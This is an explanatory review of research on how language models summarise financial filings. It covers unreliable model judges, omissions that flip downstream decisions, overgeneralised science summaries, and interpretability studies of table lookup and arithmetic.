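Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often give another model the source and the summary and ask it whether the source supports each statement. Any error rate published from such a test reflects mistakes by both the model that wrote the summary and the model that checked it.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows how unreliable such judgements can be with financial figures. Panda took statements from the filings of 43 large US companies and inserted a single wrong number in some copies, for example by changing net income in one place so that it no longer matched the figure elsewhere. Models then had to say whether each set of statements was consistent. The main comparison, from May 2026, used 43 sets without an inserted error and 62 with one.

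Seven of the 14 models that completed the test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every set, even the clean ones. They therefore caught every planted error, but this doesn't show that they could tell faulty sets from clean ones. GPT-4.1 cleared only two of the 43 clean sets. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, the discrepancy it had calculated was real but harmless. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statements that Panda supplied left out Cisco's other current assets.

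This mistake was partly due to Panda's prompt, which listed relationships for the model to check without warning that some items were missing. So the result does not show that these models always raise false alarms. Panda tried other prompts on only one of the seven models, MiniMax M2.5, which still reported errors everywhere.

Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on the 105 sets. Some of the planted numbers had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model's answers sometimes cited the decimals as suspicious. When Panda rounded the planted numbers to match the figures around them, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors and again raised no false alarms.

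Even a judge that good can overstate a low error rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and that a judge flags 79% of the wrong statements but also 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about eight real errors and 50 correct statements, so a researcher who trusted it would report an error rate of nearly 6% when the true rate was 1%. Panda's test included only 43 clean sets, too few to rule out a 5% false-alarm rate. The problem grows as models improve, because false alarms make up a larger share of the errors a judge reports.

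Small open models are much weaker judges. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which covers 15 types of error in financial documents, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off found 19% of the errors, and only 16% of its objections were correct.

Researchers have tried to make judging more reliable in two ways. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which gives the judging model examples of unfaithful statements that people have already identified. *VeriFin* (2026) instead uses fixed rules to make the final decision. In a test on 600 claims that models had written about company filings, it accepted 436 correct claims by a model called Fin-o1 and no wrong ones, but it also rejected 49 correct claims. A bank might accept these false rejections, which each take up a few minutes of an analyst's time, to avoid giving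 a client a wrong number. But if the system were used to measure error rates, it would overstate Fin-o1's.

Judging an answer is easier with a reference answer for comparison. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B judge answers this way and combined their verdicts. They also tested versions of all three models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the candidate questions, which people then reviewed. A model might favour answers that resemble its own, but any such bias did not help DeepSeek-V3.2 much, since it got only 20% of the single-passage questions right.

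The reference answers can be wrong too. For FAITH's main test, Zhang and colleagues kept a hidden figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that the context contained enough information to restore it. In the pilot, the three models had agreed on 287 figures, and the experts judged 11 of those, or 3.8%, impossible to restore. If the main test has a similar share, faulty test items may account for as much of Claude Sonnet 4's 4.4% failure rate as the model's own errors do. The filter also removes figures on which the models disagreed, which are probably harder, so the test may be too easy.

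Such faults remain even in tests that researchers have used for years. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a check of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and examined 69 whose official answers were disputed. They found that 63 of the official answers were wrong, and that the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases. Those 63 errors alone affect more than 1% of the 5,406 questions, so a model that answered them all correctly would have scored below 99%.

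## Summaries whose statements are true but whose message changes

A summary with no wrong figures can still give a reader the wrong idea of a company. Suppose a model writes two sentences about Tarnbrook: "Adjusted operating income rose 15.7% to $179.0 million, excluding $30.9 million of restructuring charges. The company expects further restructuring charges in 2026." Without the second sentence, the first is still true, correctly labelled and easy to confirm from the release. But a reader may now think the charges were a one-off and treat $179.0 million as a guide to next year's profit. If Tarnbrook repeats its 2025 results in 2026, charges included, operating income will be $148.1 million, 17% lower than the adjusted figure.

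A summary contains an omission when it leaves out a fact or caveat that readers need to understand the rest correctly. Checking the summary one statement at a time will not reveal the omission, because that only tests what the summary includes. A checker has to go through the source and decide, for each fact left out, whether readers needed it. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues treat omission as a separate problem from hallucination. They built a dataset and a method for detecting it.

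### No single correct selection

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a developer cannot forbid omissions. Even Tarnbrook's short extract supports seven statements about the year. Revenue, gross margin and adjusted operating income rose, operating income and operating margin fell, restructuring charges rose, and the company expects more of them. There are 35 ways to choose three of these statements, and all would pass a fact check. A summary of the first three describes a good year, while one that reports the two falls and the expected charges describes a company in difficulty.

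The details a summary should include depend on what the reader wants to know. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared model-written summaries of earnings releases from every company in the S&P 500 with forecasts, to see which details were useful. The summaries tended to include quotations from chief executives, vision statements and product launches, which rarely helped, and to leave out duller details that did. FutureSearch found much the same with 10-Ks, but said that readers who are not trying to value a company may have a different experience. It used a language model to pick out the useful details, so the test, like the summaries, depended on a model's judgement of what was important.

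Selection also matters to economists who use models to turn thousands of documents into data. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal study errors of omission and errors of injection, in which the model adds material. For *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, LeCompte had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise the risk sections of 10-Ks and the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. Using many documents helps if models drop risks at random, because the errors partly cancel out, but it does not correct for a model that drops the same kind of risk every time.

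### Measuring a change of decision

Researchers can test a summary without a correct one to compare it against, by checking whether a reader reaches the same decision from the summary as from the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to summaries of 300 management discussions from 10-Qs and 297 earnings-call transcripts. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. With the simplest prompt, a model had to pick the 20 most material facts in a document and write one bullet point for each. The summaries were about 4% as long as the originals.

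The readers were also models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each read either the full document or a summary and estimated the probabilities of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: bearish (a return below −5%), neutral, or bullish (above +5%). They were told to use only the text provided and to ignore the share price and anything they knew about the company. Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, describes the results as buy, hold or sell recommendations. This otherwise clear account omits a qualifier, since the prompt asked for the document's effect on an investor's beliefs, "not a full investment recommendation".

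Each reader read each text three times, and Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Let pₛ(v) be the average probability of outcome v given the source, and p𝒸(v) the same given the compressed text, that is, the summary. The decision is whichever outcome has the highest probability. Over N documents, the flip rate is the share whose decision changes:

Flip rate = (number of documents where the decision from the summary differs from the decision from the source) / N

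The total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the decision changes:

TVD = ½ × Σᵥ |p𝒸(v) − pₛ(v)|

For Tarnbrook, the probabilities might look like this:

| | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Summary without the caveat | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The three differences are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.25. The decision also flips from neutral to bullish. A much smaller change can also flip the decision. If neutral led bullish by 0.43 to 0.41 and the two swapped places, the distance would be only 0.02.

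Some flips would happen without any summary, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Lee and colleagues therefore had the readers reread the full documents, which flipped 7.0% of decisions for management discussions and 5.7% for calls. Simple summaries by GPT-5.4 mini flipped 31.5% and 24.9%. The average distance also rose, from 0.050 to 0.153 for management discussions and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls, so not all the flips came from nearly tied decisions.

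The readers' inconsistency does not explain the gap either. Klement reports that Gemini flipped about 11% of its decisions when it reread management discussions. The two readers averaged 7.0%, so Claude's rate must have been about 3%. With the simple summaries, Claude flipped 29.9% of its decisions and Gemini flipped 33.0%. The increase over rereading was therefore larger for Claude, the more consistent reader.

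Lee and colleagues did not test human readers. An analyst who follows a company might notice that a summary omits its restructuring, or might already know about it, whereas the model readers were told to ignore such knowledge. The flip rates therefore apply most directly to automated systems in which one model summarises and another decides. Filings from smaller companies may differ in length and content, so they could also give different results.

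### The facts that disappear

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each source into single facts and label each as headline, context or boilerplate. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as Tarnbrook's adjusted operating income of $179.0 million. A context fact, such as the expected charges, affects how to read a headline. Boilerplate is background or procedural text. Context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% in the simple summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls were shorter, so more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets.

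They then took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added the missing context facts and had the reader decide again. For management discussions, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing restored it in 16% to 19%. Some decisions therefore switch back whichever facts are added, and context itself accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. The advantage was smaller for calls, where context facts restored 33% of decisions and the other facts restored 19% to 27%.

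This is decent evidence that missing context causes some of the flips, but nearly two-thirds of the flipped management discussions stayed flipped after the context was restored. Part of the result follows from how Lee and colleagues defined context. They prompted the labelling model to consider whether the decision model would read a headline differently without the fact. It is therefore not very surprising that facts labelled as likely to affect a decision did affect it more than boilerplate. The comparison with boilerplate and random facts also doesn't show how many decisions the missing headline facts alone would have restored.

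Lee and colleagues varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents. Longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

### Overgeneralised summaries of science

Summaries of scientific papers lose qualifiers in a similar way. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in any of three ways:

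- The summary drops a quantity, so that a result about 75% of patients becomes one about patients in general.
- It puts a past result into the present tense.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

A financial summary could change the message of a release just by changing the tense. According to the release, Tarnbrook's revenue rose 7.3% in 2025. A summary that turns this into "Tarnbrook's revenue is growing" suggests that the rise is continuing, and a fact-checker could easily accept it.

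Peters and Chin-Yee tested language models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. When Llama 3.3 70B summarised them with a simple prompt, 89 of its summaries contained one. Across the prompts tested, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the abstracts for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude models did best, with changes ranging from a fall of one point to a rise of 20.

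Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of medical research with those written by human experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their abstract describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but the figure behind this, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the share. The difference is still large, but smaller than the abstract suggests.

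Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. For DeepSeek, the increase in broad conclusions was 26 points with the simple prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, improving from 11 points to 4. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the results suggest that a general request for accuracy may not stop a model from dropping the limits on a claim, perhaps because the model can follow the request by getting names and numbers right.

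### Models that lean in different directions

Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries moved a company's outlook towards bearish and others towards bullish. If compression simply removed information, one might expect the summaries to affect decisions in similar ways. When the researchers compared four summarising models in pairs, the two summaries led to the same decision for only 75% of documents on average. Some of that disagreement must come from the readers' own inconsistency. But an analyst who always uses the same model has no second summary for comparison, and so may never notice which way that model's summaries shift the outlook.

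For example, on a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as fluid and impossible to quantify yet. It also warned that the charges it had taken on older programmes did not guarantee an end to their problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary said that "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary included both the uncertainty about Golden Dome and the warning. Gemini reached a neutral decision from the transcript and from DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one from GPT's. A strict fact-checker might reject GPT's sentence as unsupported, because management had not ranked the opportunity that way, but checking GPT's statements would not reveal the missing warning.

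Changes of tone are common outside finance too. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases, though some of these differences may be classifier errors. Most changes were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than about 2% in either direction for any model.

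Alessa and colleagues also found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third. This could matter for an earnings release, where management chooses which results and quotations come first. A model with this tendency would repeat the company's emphasis without adding a false statement.

A summary's tone can affect a model that reads it, even when the facts stay the same. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) shows that models evaluated the same financial information differently depending on whether it was framed positively or negatively. So a summary that keeps every necessary fact could still shift a decision through its wording.

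### Asking for context and comparing summaries

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the flips. The table gives the average flip rate for the two readers.

| What the reader received | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Simple summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Simple summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
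| Document with less informative tokens deleted (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Summary from a prompt that asked for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Simple summaries by two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| One of two context summaries, chosen after checks against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The context prompt instructed the model to include the context needed to interpret each number, such as last year's figure or the company's forecast, and any caveats that materially changed the interpretation. The limit was still 20 bullets. This prompt removed about a third of the flips for management discussions. For calls, where the simple summaries had lost less context, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

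The prompt also explained that another model would use the bullets to make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement, and it included an instruction to preserve the direction of that judgement. An ordinary user who types "summarise this 10-Q" gives no such instruction. So the improvement may not carry over to a reader with a different purpose, such as a lender who wants to know whether the company can repay a loan.

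The method in the last row starts with two context summaries by different models. An AI agent finds points where they disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages, and selects the summary with less exaggeration and better coverage. It must make at least four checks. Lee and colleagues did not let it edit the chosen summary, because in early trials its edits tended to remove context and make decisions less faithful to the source.

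This method had the lowest average flip rates, but its advantage over the context prompt alone was small enough to be due to chance. Processing the whole set of calls cost $7.52, almost twice the $3.82 for the context prompt alone. Lee and colleagues describe its improvement over simple summaries as statistically significant for both types of document. That holds for Gemini, but not for Claude's decisions on calls, where the estimated reduction was 4.7 points and the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 10.4 points to an increase of 1.0. Even with this method, decisions flipped about three times as often as they did on rereading.

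### When the source decision is the wrong one

A flip means that the reader made a different decision from the summary than from the full document, but the decision from the full document may have been wrong. If a model was too optimistic about Tarnbrook after reading the whole release, a summary that led it to a neutral view would count as a failure in this test. Lee and colleagues did not score these decisions against later share prices.

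Lee and colleagues did compare forecasts with later returns in a separate trial, using a commercial product that predicts share returns for institutional investors. They measured the correlation between companies' predicted and actual rankings by return in the next quarter. When the product used summaries chosen by the agent instead of full documents, the correlation was 8.3% higher. With simple summaries, it was about 13% lower than with full documents. They published only these relative changes, based on disclosures over three quarters, so the gain could be luck. If the gain is real, the full document was not the best basis for a forecast, and some departures from the decision based on it may have been improvements.

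One reason could be that a model does not always use what it has read. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) kept the information about a company fixed and added unrelated text, increasing the total from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still find a risk disclosure when asked for it directly, but the disclosure's effect on their investment judgements shrank until Liu could not distinguish it from noise. The same pattern appeared when Liu removed real disclosures from 10-Ks. More capable models also showed the pattern, but at greater lengths.

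So a decision based on a long filing may already ignore a caveat, and a summary could omit the caveat and still match that decision perfectly. Liu found that summarising the filing in chunks did not solve the problem, because it discarded relevant information. A short, structured restatement of the risk next to the decision did restore the risk's influence. For Tarnbrook, that would mean repeating the warning about 2026 beside the $179.0 million, where the model makes its decision, instead of leaving it in a note under the table.

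## How a figure is copied or calculated inside the model

When a summary of Tarnbrook's release reaches the words "Operating margin fell to", the model only has to copy 12.0% from the table. If the sentence began "Adjusted operating margin rose to", the model would have to calculate 14.5%, because that figure isn't in the table. Copying and calculating use different mechanisms and go wrong in different ways. Researchers have tested parts of both mechanisms inside models, but mostly on short sentences, invented tables and standalone sums, so applying their results to a financial summary takes some inference.

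### Attention as a lookup

Attention heads do the copying. A head compares the current position with earlier positions and takes most of its information from those that match best. For the current position i, it computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ. For each position j that it can draw on, it computes a key, kⱼ, to compare with the query, and a value, vⱼ, containing the information it can pass on. The match score is the dot product of the query and key, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

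Score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

Weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Output: Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Most models also divide the score by a constant. The weights add up to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it.

A score is itself a sum of smaller matches. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. A table cell could therefore earn part of its score for being in the right row and part for being in the right year. Suppose a head gives 4 points for the row and 2 for the year, and consider only the four margin cells:

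| Cell | Row | Year | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin 2025, 12.0% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 86.5% |
| Operating margin 2024, 13.0% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11.7% |
| Gross margin 2025, 38.0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Gross margin 2024, 37.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

If the year match contributed nothing, the two operating margins would each get 49.1% of the head's attention. The model would probably not write their average, 12.5%, because the head passes on information about tokens rather than averaging their values. Both 12 and 13 would become more likely, and other heads, or the random choice among likely tokens, would determine which one the model wrote. These scores are invented, and a real model combines the output of many heads, but real models use the same formula.

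### Finding an earlier match

One kind of copying repeats whatever followed the same word last time. Olsson and colleagues described the heads responsible, called induction heads, in 2022. In the pattern that *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) describes, X is followed by Y, and when X appears again, the model predicts Y. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that this requires two heads working in sequence. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of Y also records that X came before. When X appears again, the later head matches it to that record and copies Y.

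If a summary has reached "restructuring charges of $", this mechanism would copy the 30 in 30.9 from the note under Tarnbrook's table. In the table, the first figure after "Operating margin" is for 2025, so induction would give the right answer without matching the year. If a company listed the older year first, induction would give last year's margin. This is an inference from the mechanism, which researchers have mostly studied in ordinary text.

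Kamath and colleagues studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using two sentences that mention "Aunt Sally" and then repeat "Aunt". The model correctly continued with "Sally". Some heads had marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers prevented the most involved heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", the model gave generic aunt names instead.

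In a similar sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention heads found "Sue" through two matches, one on the token after "Mary" and one on names of aunts. Such overlap makes copying robust, but it also lets a wrong candidate score well on a partial match. Kamath and colleagues did not establish how a head uses position to choose between several candidates that all fit. This problem arises when a document gives figures for two years under the same label.

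### Retrieval heads in long documents

A 10-K may mention a figure tens of thousands of tokens before the model needs it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that retrieve such distant facts. They hid an unrelated sentence, the "needle", in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked models about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its highest attention weight to that token in the needle and the model then wrote the same token.

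Retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if it copied, on average, at least 10% of a needle's tokens. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. When the researchers switched off the 50 heads that copied the largest share, every model they tested found less than half of the needles. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered one model's score by up to 23.1%.

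The failures took three forms. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model recovered only part of the needle, for example the sandwich in "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" but not the park. With more disabled, it invented an answer, and the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. Even with every head working, models sometimes copied irrelevant text because active retrieval heads had attended to the wrong section. In a financial summary, a partial copy could leave out a figure's qualifier, and copying from the wrong section could produce a real figure from the wrong place. Wu and colleagues did not test either case.

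*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same score to find which heads to improve for long documents. But unlike a needle sentence, which differs from everything around it, a figure in a 10-K can be one of dozens with almost the same label.

### A table as one line of tokens

Software often converts a table to Markdown, a plain-text format that separates cells with vertical bars, before a model reads it. Part of Tarnbrook's table would look like this:

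```
| ($ millions) | 2025 | 2024 |
| Operating income | 148.1 | 149.5 |
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Adjusted operating income | 179.0 | 154.7 |
```

A token marks the end of each row, and in the resulting sequence the 149.5 is closer to the label "Operating margin" than to its own heading, 2024. To copy a figure correctly, the heads have to match several things at different distances:

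| What must match | Where it is | A near miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Row label, just before the figures | 38.0% for operating margin | Tested by intervention in invented tables |
| Year | Heading, several rows earlier | 13.0% for operating margin | Tested by intervention in invented tables, as a column position |
| Unit | Start of the table | $148.1 for operating income | Inferred |
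| Adjusted or not | One word in the row label | $179.0 million for operating income | Inferred |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the interventions in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*. They filled tables with random entries, so that models could not answer from stored knowledge, and asked for the cell at a named row and column. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, is small, but they found the same mechanism in others with up to 32 billion parameters.

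The model found rows by matching words. When Zhang and colleagues disabled 20 heads that linked the row named in the question to its label in the table, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2%. Disabling the equivalent 20 heads for columns lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than disabling 20 random heads did. The model instead found the column mainly by counting the vertical bars in each row, starting again at each new line. Later layers copied the cell's contents to the end of the text, where the model produces its next token.

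To test the counting, the researchers swapped columns and then restored the original activity of 20 heads that tracked the column number at the bars. This restored almost all of the model's preference for the original answer (0.958, where 1 is full restoration). They also found a pattern of activity that represents a move of one column. Adding it shifted the model's focus one column to the right, and adding multiples shifted it further.

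This is the closest experimental parallel to reading the wrong year, which is one column to the right in Tarnbrook's table. The experiment shows that disturbing a model's column count can make it read the neighbouring cell, but not that this happens without interference in real summaries. The count became less accurate as tables grew, and financial tables add difficulties that the invented ones lacked. In a 10-Q, for example, the heading "Nine months ended" usually spans two columns. If the conversion gives that heading one cell and the figures below it two, the bars separating the columns no longer line up.

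Claude 3.5 Haiku shows signs of similar counting. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic identified features that were active at the separators of particular rows or columns in Markdown tables. They did not intervene on these features, but intervening on the model's count of characters in a line of text, which has a similar internal form, changed where the model broke the line. That character count was approximate, and probes reading it were typically off by about five characters.

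In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic tables, including some from airlines' annual reports. Across 16 models, early layers spread their attention over the whole table and middle layers narrowed it to a few cells. For two of the models, the researchers checked whether the right cell was among the 20 that the middle layers attended to most. It was missing in 52.8% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 74.4% of those from Qwen2.5 7B.

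Even with a generous cut-off of 20 cells, most of the errors occurred when the model failed to find the right cell. But in almost half of Llama's errors, the right cell was among the 20. Wang and colleagues did not study summaries of tables, where no question specifies the cell in advance.

Older evidence also suggests that models have trouble with labels. *Large Language Models are Complex Table Parsers* (2023) found that most of the GPT-3.5 mistakes it sampled came from wrong or missing row and column headers. *TableMaster* (2025) found that every model it tested tended to be less accurate on larger tables, with the biggest drops among weaker models.

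### When the facts are there and the answer is still wrong

A model that finds the right cell may still answer wrongly if later computation does not use it. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts they needed as text and compared their internal activity during right and wrong answers. Most of the analysis used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The main test had 5,000 questions about films, with facts written as short triples such as a title, "release year" and a date. They also tested two-step film questions and 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

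They used two measures. Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) is the share of attention on the core facts that link the question to the answer, minus the share on everything else, averaged over all heads and layers. The median in the main test was 0.727, which means that about 86% of attention went to the core facts. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the model's internal state at each answer token, hₜ, with a representation of each supporting fact, gᵢ, and keeps the closest match. For an answer of T tokens:

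SAS = (1/T) × Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Li and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by these measures and counted the wrong ones:

| SSR | SAS | Film questions, one step | Film questions, two steps | Wikipedia tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
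| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

The group with broad attention and strong alignment made the fewest errors in every test. Li and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are associated with a failure to carry the supplied facts through the MLP layers, and that the model then falls back on stored knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. In the main test, the correlation between alignment and correctness was only 0.15, so alignment accounts for about 2% of the variation in correctness. For tables, the model failed more than 80% of the time in every group, and the failure rates of the best and worst groups differed by less than seven percentage points. Li and colleagues also did not intervene on the model, so whatever caused the errors could also have caused the low alignment.

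The attention result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who linked errors to too little attention on the right cell, but the two studies measured different things. SSR averages over the entire model, while Wang and colleagues looked at a few middle layers. A model could need to concentrate attention on one cell in those layers and spread it more widely in others to include headings and units.

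Li and colleagues also trained a detector on the two measures, and it separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did. However, they defined the core facts using the known correct answer, which someone checking a new summary does not have. They also did not use financial tables. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* included financial tables in an attention study, but it examined how well models cope when someone alters a table.

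### How a model adds

When the figure is not in the document, the model has to work it out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass, without writing any steps. Two paths run in parallel:

- The rough path combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" and arrives at a sum of about 92.
- The precise path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at a sum that ends in 5.

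95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so the two paths together give the right answer. The precise path works like a memorised addition table for single digits.

The same feature for 6 plus 9 was active in text with no explicit sum. In an academic citation, the model used it to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic implies. The feature was also active in a business table, where a monthly cost column rose from $26,880 to $35,820. This suggests that a model may use its addition circuit when it reads or continues financial tables, but the researchers confirmed the feature's role only in the citation.

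The two paths fit what other researchers have found about how models represent numbers. Part of the representation grows with the number, and part repeats in a cycle, like the position of a clock hand. With a cycle of ten, 36 and 46 have the same position because they end in the same digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the combination as a helix, according to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026). *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar patterns across different models. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that similar-looking representations can function in fundamentally different ways in different models, so another model may not use the same circuit as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

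### Where longer sums go wrong

Financial figures have more digits than 36 and 59, and they require carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model estimates the carry into each column with some random error, then rounds down:

Carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Φ is the sum of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column, and ε is the error. In the sum behind Tarnbrook's adjusted operating income, 148.1 + 30.9 = 179.0, the tenths add up to exactly 10, so Φ for the units column is 1.0. Any downward error, however small, changes the carry from 1 to 0 and the answer to 178.0. For the tens column, Φ is 0.9, and an upward error of 0.1 would give 189.0. Both wrong answers look reasonable, and most of their digits are right.

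*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that, in some models, each such close carry has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others. For these models, a sum with more close carries is more likely to be wrong, regardless of the size of the numbers. Other models fit this pattern less well.

Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without written steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this effect, but they were also much less accurate. Qwen's errors suggest that a model can represent some properties of a number reliably without having the exact digits.

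### Growth rates and margins

Calculating Tarnbrook's revenue growth takes a subtraction and a division: 1,234.5 − 1,150.0 = 84.5, and 84.5 / 1,150.0 = 7.3%. Calculating the adjusted operating margin takes only one division. None of these studies traced a division of this kind, so what follows is inference. If models handle division as they handle addition and multiplication, they should usually get the size of the answer right and make more mistakes in the last digits.

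Such mistakes matter more for growth than for margins. Suppose a model estimates each ratio with an error of 1.1%, the average for Qwen's wrong products. The adjusted margin would be between 14.3% and 14.7%. The ratio of this year's revenue to last year's is 1.0735, so the same error would put growth between 6.2% and 8.5%. All three models in the FAITH pilot did worse on comparisons between periods than on direct lookups, although the test did not separate arithmetic mistakes from reading the wrong cell.

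A model doing a two-stage calculation also has to keep the intermediate result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9 and also contributed to computing 27. Other features, which responded to the form of the expression, favoured computing 27. A model calculating growth would need a similar way to use the 84.5 without writing it.

Companies often state growth rates and margins in their financial documents, and the model can copy them. An accurate "7.3%" in a summary is therefore not evidence that the model calculated it.

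### Written reasoning and calculators

When a model writes out its steps, it can reuse intermediate results from the text instead of holding them inside a single pass. Once it has written "84.5", for example, attention heads can copy that number into the next step. Wu and colleagues found that this copying depends on certain attention heads, called retrieval heads. Disabling them badly hurt a model's performance when it reasoned in writing, but made little difference when it answered directly from stored knowledge.

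Written reasoning also helps models read tables. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 69.8% to 82.3% for Table-R1-7B, a model trained specifically on tables. When the models gave their final answer after reasoning, their middle and later layers attended slightly less to the table than when they answered directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that these layers draw on the nearby reasoning instead. If so, a model that misreads a figure in its first step is likely to repeat the error in its final answer without checking the table again.

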